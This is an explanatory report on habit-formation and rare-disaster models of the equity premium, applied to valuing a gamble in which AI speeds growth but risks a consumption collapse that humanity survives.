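# Habit, Rising Risk Aversion and Consumption Disasters: Weighing Faster AI Growth against a Collapse Short of Extinction

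## The decision and the ideas it needs

Habit formation and rare disasters are two ideas from financial economics that try to explain why people demand such a large reward for holding risky assets. In a habit model, people judge their consumption against a level they have grown used to, so a fall towards that level hurts far more than its size alone would suggest. Campbell and Cochrane (1999) built the best-known habit model in *By Force of Habit*. In a rare-disaster model, people have more ordinary tastes but face a small chance each year of a very deep fall in consumption, such as in a great depression.

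The two ideas also apply outside finance, to a decision about artificial intelligence. Suppose a new generation of AI systems would make the economy grow much faster, but with some chance of a collapse, meaning a deep fall in consumption per person that humanity survives. A society can accept this gamble or keep growing as before. How large a chance of collapse is worth accepting? Jones (2023) asked the same kind of question about extinction in *The A.I. Dilemma* and answered it with a simple growth model. No published paper seems to have combined habits and disasters to value a gamble on AI, so the calculation below is new. Its parts come from the literature, but no referee has checked the whole calculation.

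### Utility, risk and time

Consumption, C, means the goods and services a person uses in a year. Utility, u(C), is a number for the satisfaction they bring, and marginal utility is the extra satisfaction from one more unit. Marginal utility falls as people grow richer. Most work on growth and asset prices uses a form called power utility:

u(C) = C^(1−γ) / (1−γ), or log C when γ = 1.

Marginal utility is then C^(−γ), where γ is the coefficient of relative risk aversion. A 1 per cent fall in consumption raises marginal utility by about γ per cent, whether a person is rich or poor. A gamble's expected utility is the sum of the utilities of its outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. A person who follows the theory picks the option with the highest expected utility.

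A person's choice about whether to take a gamble can depend heavily on γ. Suppose someone whose consumption is 1 is offered a gamble with an even chance of raising it by half, to 1.5, or cutting it by a third, to 0.67. The average outcome is 1.08, so someone who cared only about averages would accept. At γ = 1 the utilities of the two outcomes are +0.405 and −0.405, which cancel, so the person is indifferent. At γ = 2 utility is −1/C, which gives −1 today, −0.67 after the rise and −1.5 after the fall. The gamble's expected utility is then −1.08, which is lower than today's −1, and the person would give up nearly 8 per cent of consumption to avoid it. She would accept only if the chance of the fall were below 40 per cent, compared with 50 per cent at γ = 1.

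Utility also has a ceiling whenever γ is above 1. At γ = 2 the ceiling is zero, so boundless wealth would add only 1 to the person's current utility of −1, the same amount she would lose if her consumption were halved. Much of Jones's caution about AI depends on this ceiling.

Outcomes also arrive at different dates. Discounting accounts for this by giving utility t years ahead the weight β^t, where β is the weight on utility one year ahead relative to utility now. Campbell and Cochrane use a β of 0.89, so the weight halves in six years and falls to 31 per cent in ten. They chose this figure to make the interest rate in their model match the return on US Treasury bills after inflation, so it reflects market behaviour rather than a judgement about what the living owe to later generations. Jones discounts at an effective 2 per cent a year in his main dynamic calculation, half of it for mortality,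 so utility ten years ahead keeps 82 per cent of its weight. The difference matters here because the gains from faster growth build up over decades, while the collapse comes at once.

### The two jobs of γ

Power utility has a single number for attitudes to consumption, and the AI decision makes two demands on it.

γ is used to value both slow gains in living standards and sudden losses. With γ = 2 and growth of 1.89 per cent a year, people ten years from now are 21 per cent richer than people today, and an extra unit of consumption is worth 31 per cent less to them. With growth of 10 per cent a year, they are 2.7 times as rich and the extra unit is worth 86 per cent less. A higher γ makes the value of further growth fall faster and makes sudden losses hurt more.

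These attitudes need not go together. Someone may be willing to wait for a higher standard of living yet dread losing their current one. Barsky, Juster and colleagues (1997), in *Preference Parameters and Behavioral Heterogeneity*, measured both attitudes using answers to hypothetical questions in the Health and Retirement Study, an American survey. Under power utility, a person's tolerance of risk and willingness to shift consumption between dates both equal 1/γ, so the two measures should be correlated across people, but they were essentially uncorrelated. Noisy answers would weaken any correlation, so this does not prove that the attitudes are independent, but it does not support using a single γ for both.

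Mehra and Prescott (1985), in *The Equity Premium*, collected estimates of γ from studies of portfolios, farmers, business cycles and saving over the life cycle. Most were between 1 and 2. Mehra and Prescott conceded that one could challenge any of these studies, and allowed γ to go as high as 10 in their own work. Even a value of 10 was far too low to explain what shares had earned.

### The equity premium puzzle and two rival answers

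Mehra and Prescott found that between 1889 and 1978 American shares returned 6.98 per cent a year after inflation, while safe short-term debt returned 0.80 per cent. The difference, 6.18 per cent, is the equity premium. Theory predicts some premium because shares tend to do badly when consumption is low and marginal utility is high. But American consumption per person varies so little from year to year that the largest premium their model could produce was 0.35 per cent. Raising γ can close the gap, but it makes the safe interest rate implausibly high. Campbell and Cochrane calculate that power utility needs a γ of at least 41 to match the reward for risk in postwar data. At that value, people who expect to be richer want to borrow so much against the future that the safe interest rate would exceed 90 per cent a year. Avoiding this requires a β of 1.90, which means caring almost twice as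 much about next year as about this one.

The same conflict would ruin the AI calculation. In the small gamble above, a person with γ = 41 would refuse a 50% rise in consumption if it came with more than about a one-in-eleven-million chance of losing a third. After ten years of ordinary growth, an extra unit of consumption would be worth less than a two-thousandth of what it is worth today. Such a planner would turn down nearly any growth that carried any risk. But a planner with γ = 2 would fear ordinary recessions too little to explain the observed premium on shares.

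Habit models deal with this by making people fear that consumption will fall towards their habit. In the Campbell–Cochrane model, utility is (C − X)^(1−γ)/(1−γ), where X is the habit. The habit is external, meaning that it slowly follows average consumption across the population and no individual can influence it. The surplus consumption ratio, S = (C − X)/C, is the share of consumption above the habit. If consumption drops slightly while the habit stays fixed, marginal utility rises by about γ/S per cent for each per cent of consumption lost. The ratio γ/S is called the local curvature. In the model's normal state S is about 0.057, so with γ = 2 the local curvature is about 35. A 0.1 per cent fall in consumption then raises marginal utility by 3.6 per cent, compared with 0.2 per cent under power utility with the same γ.

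When consumption grows slowly enough for the habit to keep pace, S stays constant and C − X equals S times C. The formula then reduces to power utility with γ = 2, multiplied by a constant. So γ is the curvature to use for valuing gradual gains, and γ/S is the one for small sudden losses. According to Campbell and Cochrane, this difference explains why people fear recessions so much even though the output lost is small compared with a few years' growth.

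People in the habit model are still highly risk averse. In *The Habit Habit*, a retrospective on the model, Cochrane (2016) concedes that it meets every requirement of the puzzle except low risk aversion, and adds that no other model has fully solved the puzzle either. Whether a society should adopt such risk-averse preferences when it decides about AI is a separate question from whether they fit share prices.

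Rare-disaster models keep preferences the same and change the risk people face. Tsai and Wachter (2015), in *Disaster Risk and its Implications for Asset Pricing*, illustrate this with American consumption since 1929. If changes in consumption are treated as draws from a normal distribution, a premium of 4.8 per cent requires a γ of about 102. (This is higher than 41 partly because shares here are no more volatile than consumption.) If there is instead a 1 per cent chance each year of a 25 per cent fall, roughly the fall of the Great Depression, a γ of 10.5 is enough, and later calibrations need an even lower value. If such disasters are possible, the long postwar calm is little guide to the true danger, because small fluctuations carry no information about rare large ones.

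The two answers are rivals because each is meant to explain the whole premium. In Campbell and Cochrane's model, investors dislike shares because shares fall in recessions, which are temporary, while in disaster models they dislike them because of a small chance of an enormous loss. An AI collapse is a disaster in its size and suddenness, but how much it hurts may depend on habit. Even so, the two models can't simply be added together, because the sum would explain the premium twice. Campbell and Cochrane note that their calibration leaves out extremely bad states, and that a less ambitious one could have a considerably larger average surplus.

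Epstein and Zin (1989), in *Substitution, Risk Aversion, and the Temporal Behavior of Consumption and Asset Returns*, split γ in two without habits by giving attitudes to risk and to timing a parameter each, and many disaster models use their approach. The split may not be clean. *Disentangling Risk Aversion and Intertemporal Substitution Through a Reference Level* argues that one cannot interpret the risk parameter on its own, because the more willing people are to shift consumption over time, the more it understates their true aversion to risk. Kubler, Selden and Wei (2026) are still working out when the roles of time and risk preferences can be separated unambiguously. Habits have a clearer advantage for the present purpose because risk aversion in the Campbell–Cochrane model rises as consumption falls, while Epstein and Zin's parameters stay fixed.

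### The running example and the break-even probability

This report uses the same numbers throughout. If society refuses the AI, consumption per person grows at 1.89 per cent a year, the average in Campbell and Cochrane's postwar data. If it accepts and all goes well, growth rises to 10 per cent. American growth has averaged about 2 per cent for 150 years, and Jones chose the higher figure to give AI the benefit of the doubt. If society accepts and things go badly, consumption falls at once and then grows at 1.89 per cent a year from the lower level.

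| Quantity | Value | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Growth without the AI | 1.89% a year | Campbell and Cochrane |
| Growth if the AI succeeds | 10% a year | Jones |
| Immediate fall in a collapse | 10%, or one third | Illustrative choice |
| Growth after a collapse | 1.89% a year | Illustrative choice |
| γ | 2, with 1 for comparison | 2 from Campbell and Cochrane |
| Discount factor β | 0.89 a year | Campbell and Cochrane |

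All growth rates are continuously compounded. After twenty years, consumption is 1.46 times today's level without the AI, 7.4 times with it, and 0.97 times after a collapse of one third. The fall is permanent in that consumption never returns to the path it would have followed, but it regains its old level after about 21 years, or after five and a half if the fall is 10 per cent.

The break-even probability is the chance of collapse at which a planner, weighing everyone's utility alike, is indifferent between accepting and refusing. Write V for the discounted sum of utility along a path. Accepting is worth (1 − p) × V(fast) + p × V(collapse), where p is the chance of collapse, and refusing is worth V(normal). Setting the two equal gives

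p* = [V(fast) − V(normal)] / [V(fast) − V(collapse)].

The numerator is the gain from faster growth, and the denominator is the difference between the good outcome and the bad one. The planner accepts if p is below p*. p is a single probability, resolved once at the start, not a yearly rate like the 1 per cent in the disaster example.

Jones's cutoff for extinction follows the same logic but also requires a judgment of how much better life is than death. He values a year of life at six times a year's consumption. In a collapse that everyone survives, any constant added to yearly utility cancels out of p*, so the cutoff doesn't depend on the value of life. This simplifies the calculation, but it leaves out the deaths that an actual one-third fall in consumption would very probably cause.

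Finding p* with a habit takes several steps. The first is to specify the habit and the rule by which it follows consumption. The second is to describe the collapse, since its probability, depth, speed and chance of recovery all affect how much harm it does, and history offers some evidence on each. The third is to decide how the habit reacts to a sudden fall. This has to be settled before calibration because the habit is normally about 94 per cent of consumption. If it stayed there, even the 10 per cent fall would leave people below it. Power utility is undefined below the habit, and Cochrane calls being there "a fate worse than death". The fourth step is to calibrate habit and disasters together, so that they jointly account for the equity premium. The last is to value the gamble with and without a habit, and to judge whether the resulting p* should guide anyone's decisions.

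## Specifying the habit: the Campbell–Cochrane model

With γ = 2, utility in the Campbell–Cochrane model is −1/(C − X). The rule for how the habit X follows consumption C is more complicated, and most of the model's behaviour depends on it.

### Surplus consumption and the rule for the habit

Suppose consumption is 100 and the habit is 94.3, which is the model's normal state. The surplus is 5.7, so S = 0.057. If consumption drops by 1 and the habit stays the same, the surplus falls to 4.7, a loss of 17.5 per cent. Marginal utility, which is 1/(C − X)² when γ = 2, then rises by 47 per cent. Using the local curvature of 35 would give a rise of 35 per cent, but that calculation is exact only for tiny changes. The surplus shrinks as consumption falls, so each further fall of the same size lowers utility by more than the one before.

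Campbell and Cochrane don't write an equation for X itself. They write one for s, the logarithm of S, and the habit follows from X = C(1 − S). The rule is

s(t+1) = (1 − φ)s̄ + φs(t) + λ(s(t)) × (Δc(t+1) − g).

Here Δc is the growth in the logarithm of average consumption and g is its normal rate. The steady state, s̄, is the value to which s returns when consumption grows at exactly g. The persistence, φ, determines how slowly it returns. With φ = 0.87, a gap between s and s̄ shrinks by 13 per cent each year and by half in five years. The last term changes s by the surprise in consumption growth, Δc − g, multiplied by the sensitivity function, λ.

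Because the rule applies to the logarithm of S, S can become very small but can't reach zero, so consumption always stays above the habit. In several earlier habit models, consumption could fall below it. One fix was to make utility depend on the ratio C/X instead of the difference C − X, but then risk aversion doesn't change as consumption falls, and Campbell and Cochrane wanted it to.

Near the steady state, the habit is roughly a weighted average of past consumption, with weights that shrink by 13 per cent for each year further back. About half the weight falls on the last five years. Cochrane used a simple average of this kind to compare consumption with share prices around the 2008 financial crisis. Consumption rose relative to the average in the boom and fell relative to it in the crash, as did share prices relative to dividends.

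The habit depends on everyone's consumption, so inequality poses a problem. If everyone shared a habit of 94 per cent of average consumption, anyone consuming 10 per cent less than average would fall below it. Campbell and Cochrane offer two ways to avoid this. Each person may compare herself with a reference group of similar wealth, so that a poor person has a low habit and the same S as a rich one. Or people may share a habit while each receives a fixed share of the total surplus. In both cases everyone's marginal utility rises and falls in proportion, and the economy behaves as if it contained a single average person. These assumptions make the model consistent with inequality, but they are not evidence that people's habits work this way.

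### Three conditions that fix the sensitivity function

Campbell and Cochrane chose λ by working backwards from what they wanted the model to do. Their first condition is that the safe interest rate should be constant. In the data, the return on Treasury bills after inflation varies little and has no close link to recessions, while many habit models produce wild swings in it. If consumption growth varies around g with standard deviation σ, the safe rate in the model is

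r = −ln β + γg − γ(1 − φ)(s − s̄) − ½γ²σ²[1 + λ(s)]².

The first two terms reflect impatience and the wish to borrow against a richer future. The third raises the interest rate in bad times, when s is below s̄, because people expect their surplus to recover as the habit adjusts and want to borrow against that recovery. The fourth term, precautionary saving, lowers the rate because people fear a further fall. For the rate to stay constant as s changes, changes in the last two terms must cancel out. This requires (1 + λ)² to fall linearly as s rises, so λ must be a square root minus one. *Habits*, a set of teaching notes on Cochrane's website, gives the derivation line by line.

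The second condition is that the habit should be predetermined, meaning that it depends only on past consumption, because other people's consumption normally takes a while to affect what a person is used to. If the habit is fixed, a 1 per cent change in consumption changes S by 1/S − 1 per cent, so at the steady state λ must equal 1/S̄ − 1, where S̄ is the steady-state surplus ratio.

The third condition extends this to the neighbourhood of the steady state, and it also ensures that the habit never moves in the opposite direction to consumption. Mathematically, it requires λ to have a slope of −1/S̄ at s̄. The first condition ties the slope of the precautionary term to γ(1 − φ). Putting the two together gives γσ²/S̄² = 1 − φ, and the whole specification follows:

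S̄ = σ√(γ/(1 − φ))

λ(s) = (1/S̄)√(1 − 2(s − s̄)) − 1 for s up to s_max, and zero above it

s_max = s̄ + ½(1 − S̄²).

At s_max the square-root formula reaches zero. Setting λ to zero beyond that point stops good news from lowering the surplus.

Away from the steady state, the habit moves partly with current consumption, so consumption stays above the habit even after a large fall. The table below follows from the formulas and the calibration in the next subsection. The last column differs from local curvature because it allows the habit to move.

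| Surplus ratio S | Local curvature γ/S | Sensitivity λ | Fall in habit per 1% fall in consumption | Rise in marginal utility per 1% fall, habit moving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.020 | 100 | 29.9 | 0.39% | 62% |
| 0.041 | 49 | 21.6 | 0.08% | 45% |
| 0.057 (steady state) | 35 | 16.5 | 0 | 35% |
| 0.080 | 25 | 9.0 | 0.22% | 20% |
| 0.094 (maximum) | 21 | 0 | 1% | 2% |

Local curvature rises from 21 at the top of a boom to 100 when only 2 per cent of people's consumption is above the habit (S = 0.02). Marginal utility responds less than these figures imply because the habit moves with consumption. At S = 0.02, the habit absorbs about two-fifths of each further small fall, so a 1 per cent fall in consumption raises marginal utility by 62 per cent rather than 100. At the maximum S, the habit moves in proportion to consumption, so a 1 per cent fall raises marginal utility by only 2 per cent, which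 is the effect of γ alone.

Cochrane calls the constant interest rate a "knife-edge", chosen to show that a habit model need not produce large swings in rates. Small changes to λ allow the rate to vary. But the assumption of a constant rate also produces the square root in λ, which determines how the habit behaves far from the steady state. This hardly matters for ordinary recessions but matters a great deal for a collapse, and peacetime Treasury bill rates do not test whether the square root is right in a collapse.

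### The calibration

Campbell and Cochrane matched the model to American data for 1947–95. They measured consumption as spending per person on services and on goods that don't last, such as food and fuel.

| Quantity | Value a year | How Campbell and Cochrane set it |
|---|---|---|
| Mean growth, g | 1.89% | Average growth in the data |
| Standard deviation of growth, σ | 1.50% | Variability of growth in the data |
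| Safe interest rate, r | 0.94% | Average return on Treasury bills after inflation |
| Persistence, φ | 0.87 | Persistence of share prices relative to dividends |
| Utility curvature, γ | 2 | Search for the value that matches the reward for risk |
| Discount factor, β | 0.89 | Follows from the safe rate |
| Steady-state surplus, S̄ | 0.057 | Follows from σ, φ and γ |
| Maximum surplus, S_max | 0.094 | Follows from S̄ |

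The model runs in months, so the published S̄ = 0.057 comes from the monthly equivalents of σ and φ. Using the annual values gives 0.059 instead. The discount factor β comes from solving the interest-rate equation. At the steady state, impatience adds 11.01 percentage points to the interest rate, expected growth adds 3.78 and precautionary saving subtracts 13.85, which leaves 0.94 percent. The implied β is about 0.896, which some later papers round to 0.90.

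Campbell and Cochrane used share prices to infer how quickly people adapt, and a formula designed to keep the interest rate constant to infer the size of the surplus. These numbers, including the figure of 94 per cent for habit as a share of consumption, therefore come from fitting the model to financial markets, not from evidence about habits.

The results also depend on the period used to calibrate the model. Dividing γ by the formula for S̄ gives a steady-state curvature of √(γ(1 − φ))/σ, so people in the model fear a given fall more when consumption growth has varied less. It varied unusually little after the war. Campbell and Cochrane also looked at a data set going back to the late nineteenth century, in which consumption growth varied nearly three times as much and the reward for risk was about half as large. A γ of about 0.7 was enough to match it. With the figures for that period,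 the formula gives a local curvature of roughly 10 instead of 35. Campbell and Cochrane preferred the postwar data because those data are harder to explain. That is a good reason when testing a theory of share prices, but a weaker one when choosing how much a society should fear a collapse.

### An ordinary recession, year by year

Suppose the economy is at its steady state and consumption falls 2 per cent short of what people expected. Since they expected growth of 1.89 per cent, consumption slips by about 0.1 per cent over the year. It then grows at the normal rate but never makes up the lost 2 per cent.

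At the steady state λ is 16.5, so s drops by 16.5 × 0.02 = 0.33 and the surplus ratio falls from 0.057 to 0.041. After that, the gap between s and its steady state is each year 87 per cent of what it was the year before.

| Time | Surplus ratio S | Local curvature | Marginal utility, with no recession = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.057 | 35 | 1.00 |
| Year of the recession | 0.041 | 49 | 2.02 |
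| 1 year later | 0.043 | 47 | 1.85 |
| 2 years later | 0.044 | 45 | 1.72 |
| 3 years later | 0.046 | 44 | 1.61 |
| 4 years later | 0.047 | 42 | 1.52 |
| 5 years later | 0.048 | 41 | 1.45 |
| 10 years later | 0.053 | 38 | 1.23 |
| Long run | 0.057 | 35 | 1.04 |

In the habit model, a 2 per cent shortfall in consumption doubles marginal utility. Under power utility with the same γ, it would raise marginal utility permanently by 4 per cent. The increase in the habit model takes decades to shrink to 4 per cent, even though consumption has grown at its normal rate since the first year. It shrinks only because the habit grows more slowly than it would have without the recession, until people are used to the lower path of consumption.

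The safe interest rate stays constant in the recession because two large effects cancel. In the year the recession strikes, people's wish to borrow against better times would by itself raise the rate by 9.2 percentage points, but their fear of a further fall in consumption lowers it by the same amount. Risky assets must offer a higher return to attract buyers. The largest reward any asset can offer per unit of risk, about γσ(1 + λ), rises from 0.53 to 0.68.

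The table treats the year as a single step. If the shortfall builds up evenly over twelve months, λ rises along the way and S ends the year at 0.040 instead of 0.041, which is a harmless difference. For deep and sudden falls, the result depends on how one extends the model to jumps, as Campbell and Cochrane argued in their response to critics, *The Fragile Benefits of Endowment Destruction* (2015).

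### What the model explains about share prices

The case for these preferences rests on how well they account for financial markets. Campbell and Cochrane simulated 500,000 months of random consumption growth, calculated what people with these preferences would pay for shares, and compared the results with the data. In the simplest version, a share is a claim to total consumption. Average returns hardly changed when they instead treated a share as a claim to dividends that vary far more than consumption and have a correlation of only 0.2 with it.

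Campbell and Cochrane chose γ to match the Sharpe ratio, which is the average return on shares in excess of the safe rate divided by the standard deviation of that excess return. It was 0.43 in the postwar data. Matching the ratio does not guarantee that either part is the right size, since an average excess return of 0.43 per cent with a standard deviation of 1 per cent would give the same figure. Comparing each part with the data separately is a better test, and the model matched both almost exactly.

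This success depended partly on a numerical approximation. The model has no formula for share prices, so one has to guess how the price-dividend ratio depends on S, use the guess to compute a better one, and repeat until the answer settles. Campbell and Cochrane did this at 17 values of S and interpolated between them. Wachter (2005), in *Solving Models with External Habit*, repeated the calculation with about a thousand values, some much closer to S = 0, and also used a second solution method. Her two methods agreed on the fine grid, and the answer stopped changing as she made the grid finer.

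| Statistic | Data, 1947–95 | Campbell and Cochrane | Wachter, fine grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharpe ratio | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.47 |
| Equity premium, % a year | 6.7 | 6.6 | 3.9 |
| Standard deviation of excess returns, % | 15.7 | 15.2 | 8.2 |
| Average price/dividend ratio | 24.7 | 18.3 | 34.5 |
| Standard deviation of log price/dividend ratio | 0.26 | 0.27 | 0.13 |
| Persistence of price/dividend ratio | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.84 |

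With the published parameters, the model explains the reward per unit of risk but only about 60 per cent of the equity premium and half of the volatility. In the accurate solution, shares are more expensive and less volatile than in the data.

Wachter also solved a version with different parameters that lets the safe rate vary and uses consumption data from 1952 to 2004. It produced a premium of 5.7 per cent, against 5.2 in the data, and a standard deviation of 16.1 per cent, against 15.9, so the habit mechanism can still generate realistic share prices. But consumption in her data was even less volatile, with a standard deviation of 0.86 per cent, and her parameters imply an S̄ of about 0.04 and a local curvature of about 50. The curvature of 35 is therefore one of several estimates, which vary widely with the sample. This weakens the argument that financial market data confirm this particular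 set of numbers, but it does not change the arithmetic of the AI decision, which depends on the utility function and the habit rule, not on share prices.

In the model, expected growth and the safe rate are constant, so every movement in the price/dividend ratio comes from changes in the reward people demand for risk. After a fall in consumption they demand more, so shares become cheap and returns over the following years are high. In the simulations, the price/dividend ratio predicts 13 per cent of the variation in the next year's excess returns and 55 per cent of the variation over seven years, compared with 18 and 65 per cent in the postwar data. Those simulations use the coarse grid, and Wachter didn't repeat them.

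Campbell and Cochrane then fed actual consumption data into the model to see what share prices it would predict. The predictions followed many of the century's swings, including the 1920s boom, but did badly in the early 1990s, when share prices rose despite slow consumption growth. For the Great Depression, the model predicted a larger fall in share prices than occurred. The Depression is the closest event in the data to a collapse, so this is some evidence that the model exaggerates people's reaction to very bad times, though one episode isn't enough to establish it.

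The model also generates rare disasters in marginal utility, though not in consumption. S is usually a little above its steady state, but its distribution has a long tail of low values, because after a run of ordinary bad years each further bad year lowers S by a larger percentage. The tail is so heavy that S^(−γ), which drives marginal utility, has no finite variance in the long run. This is why shares in the model earn a premium even over long periods, when temporary falls in price should reverse. The model's fit therefore depends partly on very low values of S, which can be checked against almost no data.

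### Local curvature and aversion to risks to wealth

Beside the formula γ/S, the notes in *Habits* carry the warning "Not risk aversion!" Economists usually define risk aversion by a person's attitude to bets on her wealth, and people don't have to consume a gain or loss of wealth at once. The two measures are linked by

risk aversion over wealth = local curvature × the percentage change in consumption per 1% change in wealth.

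Risk aversion over wealth would equal the local curvature of utility if consumption moved in proportion to wealth, but in the Campbell–Cochrane model consumption moves by more. If only one person wins a prize, her consumption moves further above the habit for good, because her own spending doesn't affect the habit. She feels safer and saves less as a precaution, so at first her consumption rises more than in proportion to her wealth. Campbell and Cochrane calculate that risk aversion over wealth is about 80 at the steady state, roughly twice the local curvature. It is still about 60 at the maximum surplus and reaches the hundreds when the surplus is low.

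A risk aversion of 80 is extreme. Someone that risk-averse would pay nearly 0.4 per cent of her wealth to avoid an even chance of gaining or losing 1 per cent of it. With a risk aversion of 2 she would pay 0.01 per cent. Campbell and Cochrane reply that surveys of attitudes to risk use bets far outside ordinary experience, which people may find hard to judge. Risk aversion is lower in other habit models because people in them adjust their consumption slowly after a windfall. But they do adjust eventually, so over long periods consumption in those models is as volatile as share returns, whereas in the data it is less volatile.

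A planner deciding about AI for a society has to follow consumption and the habit together along each possible path and add up the resulting utility. Neither 35 nor 80 is the right number for this decision. Risk aversion over wealth describes one person's gamble while everyone else's consumption, and therefore the habit, stays the same, whereas an AI collapse would hit everyone together and the habit would adjust. Local curvature describes small changes before the habit has moved.

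A planner must also take account of something that individuals ignore. When everyone consumes more today, everyone's habit is higher tomorrow, which takes back part of the gain. The notes in *Habits* work out a simple case, in which the habit is θ times a sum of past consumption with weights φ, φ² and so on, and the safe return exactly offsets impatience. The value of an extra unit of consumption to society is then the value an individual sees multiplied by

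1 − θβφ/(1 − βφ).

With β = 0.89, φ = 0.87 and a habit at 94.3 per cent of steady consumption, this factor is about 0.52, so later habits cancel almost half of the benefit. Share prices in this case are exactly the same whether or not people count the effect, because prices depend only on the ratio of marginal utilities at different dates. In the full model, the two sets of prices are close near the steady state and differ more away from it. Market data therefore provide little evidence on how much of a gain habits cancel, though according to the notes the distinction makes "a huge difference for policy and welfare analysis". The break-even calculation includes the effect, because it lets the habit change along each path when adding up utility.

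In the 1995 working-paper version of their article, Campbell and Cochrane concluded that because their model captures the equity premium, it implies that economic fluctuations are harmful to welfare. Economists who use power utility with a low γ usually find that fluctuations do very little harm. The recession table shows why the results differ, since almost all the harm from a 2 per cent shortfall comes in the years before the habit adjusts.

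### Why steady growth and sudden loss count differently

Once the habit has adjusted, S is constant, so growing richer does not bring a society closer to its habit, and utility is −1/(S × C). If people in normal times lose 1 per cent of their consumption overnight, utility becomes 21 per cent worse. If the loss is spread over enough time for the habit to adjust, utility becomes 1 per cent worse.

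Interest rates provide some evidence that the lower curvature is the right one for growth. The growth term in the safe-rate equation is γg, so with a γ of 2, an economy that grows one percentage point faster should have a safe rate two points higher. With the γ of 41 that power utility needs, the rate would be 41 points higher. Campbell and Cochrane note that differences in actual interest rates across countries or periods are nowhere near 40 times the differences in growth. This evidence rules out 41 more firmly than it supports 2.

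The rule measures consumption growth against g, which the published calibration sets at 1.89 per cent a year. If AI raised growth to 10 per cent a year, consumption would therefore be a pleasant surprise every month. S would climb from 0.057 to about 0.093 within a year and stay there, just under its maximum. This one-time rise would multiply C − X by 1.64, in addition to the growth in consumption itself. After that, utility would rise only with C, at a curvature of 2.

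One could argue instead that people would get used to fast growth as well as to high consumption, and raise g to 10 per cent. S would then stay at 0.057 and there would be no bonus. Campbell and Cochrane say that using the same g for average growth and for the habit rule is convenient but not essential, so either choice is consistent with the model. Leaving g unchanged can also produce absurd results when growth slows. If growth fell permanently by one percentage point, S would fall to about 0.002 and local curvature would exceed 1,000, even though people were still getting richer every year. The model is therefore much better suited to the collapse in the running example, after which growth returns to 1.89 per cent, than to a lasting slowdown.

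Whichever value of g one uses, the habit affects the two outcomes of the gamble unequally. However fast consumption grows, a rise in S can add at most 65 per cent to the surplus. But a sudden fall in consumption can push S from 0.057 towards zero, and utility then falls without bound.

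## Describing the collapse: probability, depth, speed and recovery

In the habit model, a sudden fall in consumption is extremely painful, but the model does not specify what kind of fall to expect. Economists have collected evidence on large falls to find out whether the fear of wars and depressions could explain the equity premium. That evidence is a fairly good guide to how deep, fast and lasting a collapse might be, but a poor one to its probability.

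### How a rare crash produces a premium

Rietz (1988), in *The Equity Risk Premium*, made one change to Mehra and Prescott's model. In their main version, consumption growth each year is a little above or below average. Rietz added a crash that has a small chance of happening each year and never happens two years in a row. After the crash, consumption grows normally from its lower level, as in the running example. If a crash halves consumption, a yearly chance of 0.3 per cent and a γ of 5.3 produce a premium of 6.15 per cent and a safe return of 0.89 per cent, close to the 6.18 and 0.80 in the data. If it cuts consumption by a quarter, a similar fit requires a yearly chance of about 1 per cent and a γ above 9.

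Mehra and Prescott rejected this solution in *The equity risk premium* (1988), a reply in the same journal issue, and the idea attracted little interest until the 2000s.

To find the size of the premium, let q be the yearly chance of a disaster (p remains the one-off chance of an AI collapse), and let b be the fraction by which both consumption and share prices fall. Suppose shares earn x more than a safe asset in a normal year, and count marginal utility in a normal year as 1. Someone who moves a little more money into shares gains x in a normal year. In a disaster she loses b, at a time when marginal utility has risen to (1 − b)^(−γ). If disasters are rare, she is indifferent when

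x = q × b × (1 − b)^(−γ).

This is the extra return that investors see for as long as no disaster happens. The average over all years is lower by the expected loss, q × b. Since disasters differ in depth, the last step is to average over them, which E stands for here:

equity premium ≈ q × E[b((1 − b)^(−γ) − 1)].

Tsai and Wachter derive the same expression in continuous time, with an extra term for ordinary fluctuations that is only 0.06 percentage points at γ = 4.

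A one-third fall with a yearly chance of 1.7 per cent raises marginal utility to 1.5⁴ = 5.06 times its normal level at γ = 4, so the premium is 0.017 × ⅓ × 4.06, or 2.3 per cent a year. The expected loss is about 0.6 per cent a year, and the rest of what investors earn in normal times compensates them for losing money when marginal utility is high. At γ = 2, marginal utility rises to 2.25 times normal, and the premium is 0.7 per cent.

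### Counting disasters

Barro (2006), in *Rare Disasters and Asset Markets in the Twentieth Century*, revived Rietz's idea by measuring how often disasters had happened. He listed every fall of at least 15 per cent in GDP per person in 35 countries over the twentieth century, leaving out five that followed the end of a war, when government spending dropped but consumer spending mostly did not. That left 60 falls, averaging 29 per cent, or a chance of 1.7 per cent a year for each country. Twenty-four reached 30 per cent and ten reached 45 per cent. The deepest, 64 per cent, were in Germany and Greece in the 1940s. Of the twenty OECD countries in the sample, only Switzerland and the United Kingdom had none of these falls.

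Most of these falls took several years. Barro counted each as a single event because, once a war starts, a country's output is likely to keep falling, and nobody knows how long the war will last or who will win. The total fall is then the natural measure of what people fear.

The table applies the premium formula to different depths, always with q = 1.7 per cent. The last row uses all sixty falls in Barro's list.

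| Depth of fall | Premium at γ = 2 | Premium at γ = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.04% | 0.09% |
| One third | 0.7% | 2.3% |
| One half | 2.6% | 12.8% |
| Barro's 60 falls | 1.0% | 5.7% |

At γ = 4, the sixty falls produce a premium about four times as large as they would if each had been 29 per cent deep. The ten deepest account for 85 per cent of the premium, and all ten date from the Second World War. So the disaster model's success depends on a few wartime catastrophes, and share prices provide almost no evidence about how people view a fall of 10 per cent. At γ = 2, the value in the running example, the same falls explain a premium of only 1 per cent.

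The formula also treats the safe asset as free of risk, but governments at war have often defaulted on their debts or let inflation destroy their value. Using consumption data and γ = 4, Tsai and Wachter find that a 40 per cent chance of default in a disaster lowers the premium from 7.2 to 4.4 per cent.

Most of the sixty events happened in the two world wars and the Great Depression, which Tsai and Wachter concede leaves "essentially three observations". Barro himself mentions that one could instead count only those three global shocks. This gives a chance of 3 per cent a year and a smaller average fall, because about half the countries had no fall of 15 per cent at those times.

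Barro (2009), in *Rare Disasters, Asset Prices, and Welfare Costs*, estimated that society would give up around 20 per cent of GDP every year to eliminate rare disasters, compared with about 1.5 per cent to eliminate ordinary fluctuations. Such estimates depend heavily on discounting. If γ is 2 and falls with the frequency and sizes in Barro's list are immediate and permanent, a planner would give up about 6 per cent of consumption each year to eliminate them when β is 0.89, but about 21 per cent at Jones's discount rate of 2 per cent.

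### Falls that take years and partly reverse

Barro and Ursúa assembled data on consumption as well as GDP in *Macroeconomic Crises since 1870* (2008) and lowered the threshold for a disaster to 10 per cent. *Rare Events and Long-Run Risks* (Barro and Jin) reports that the average consumption disaster in that study was 22 per cent deep and lasted 3.6 years, and that a γ of about 3.5 was enough to match the equity premium.

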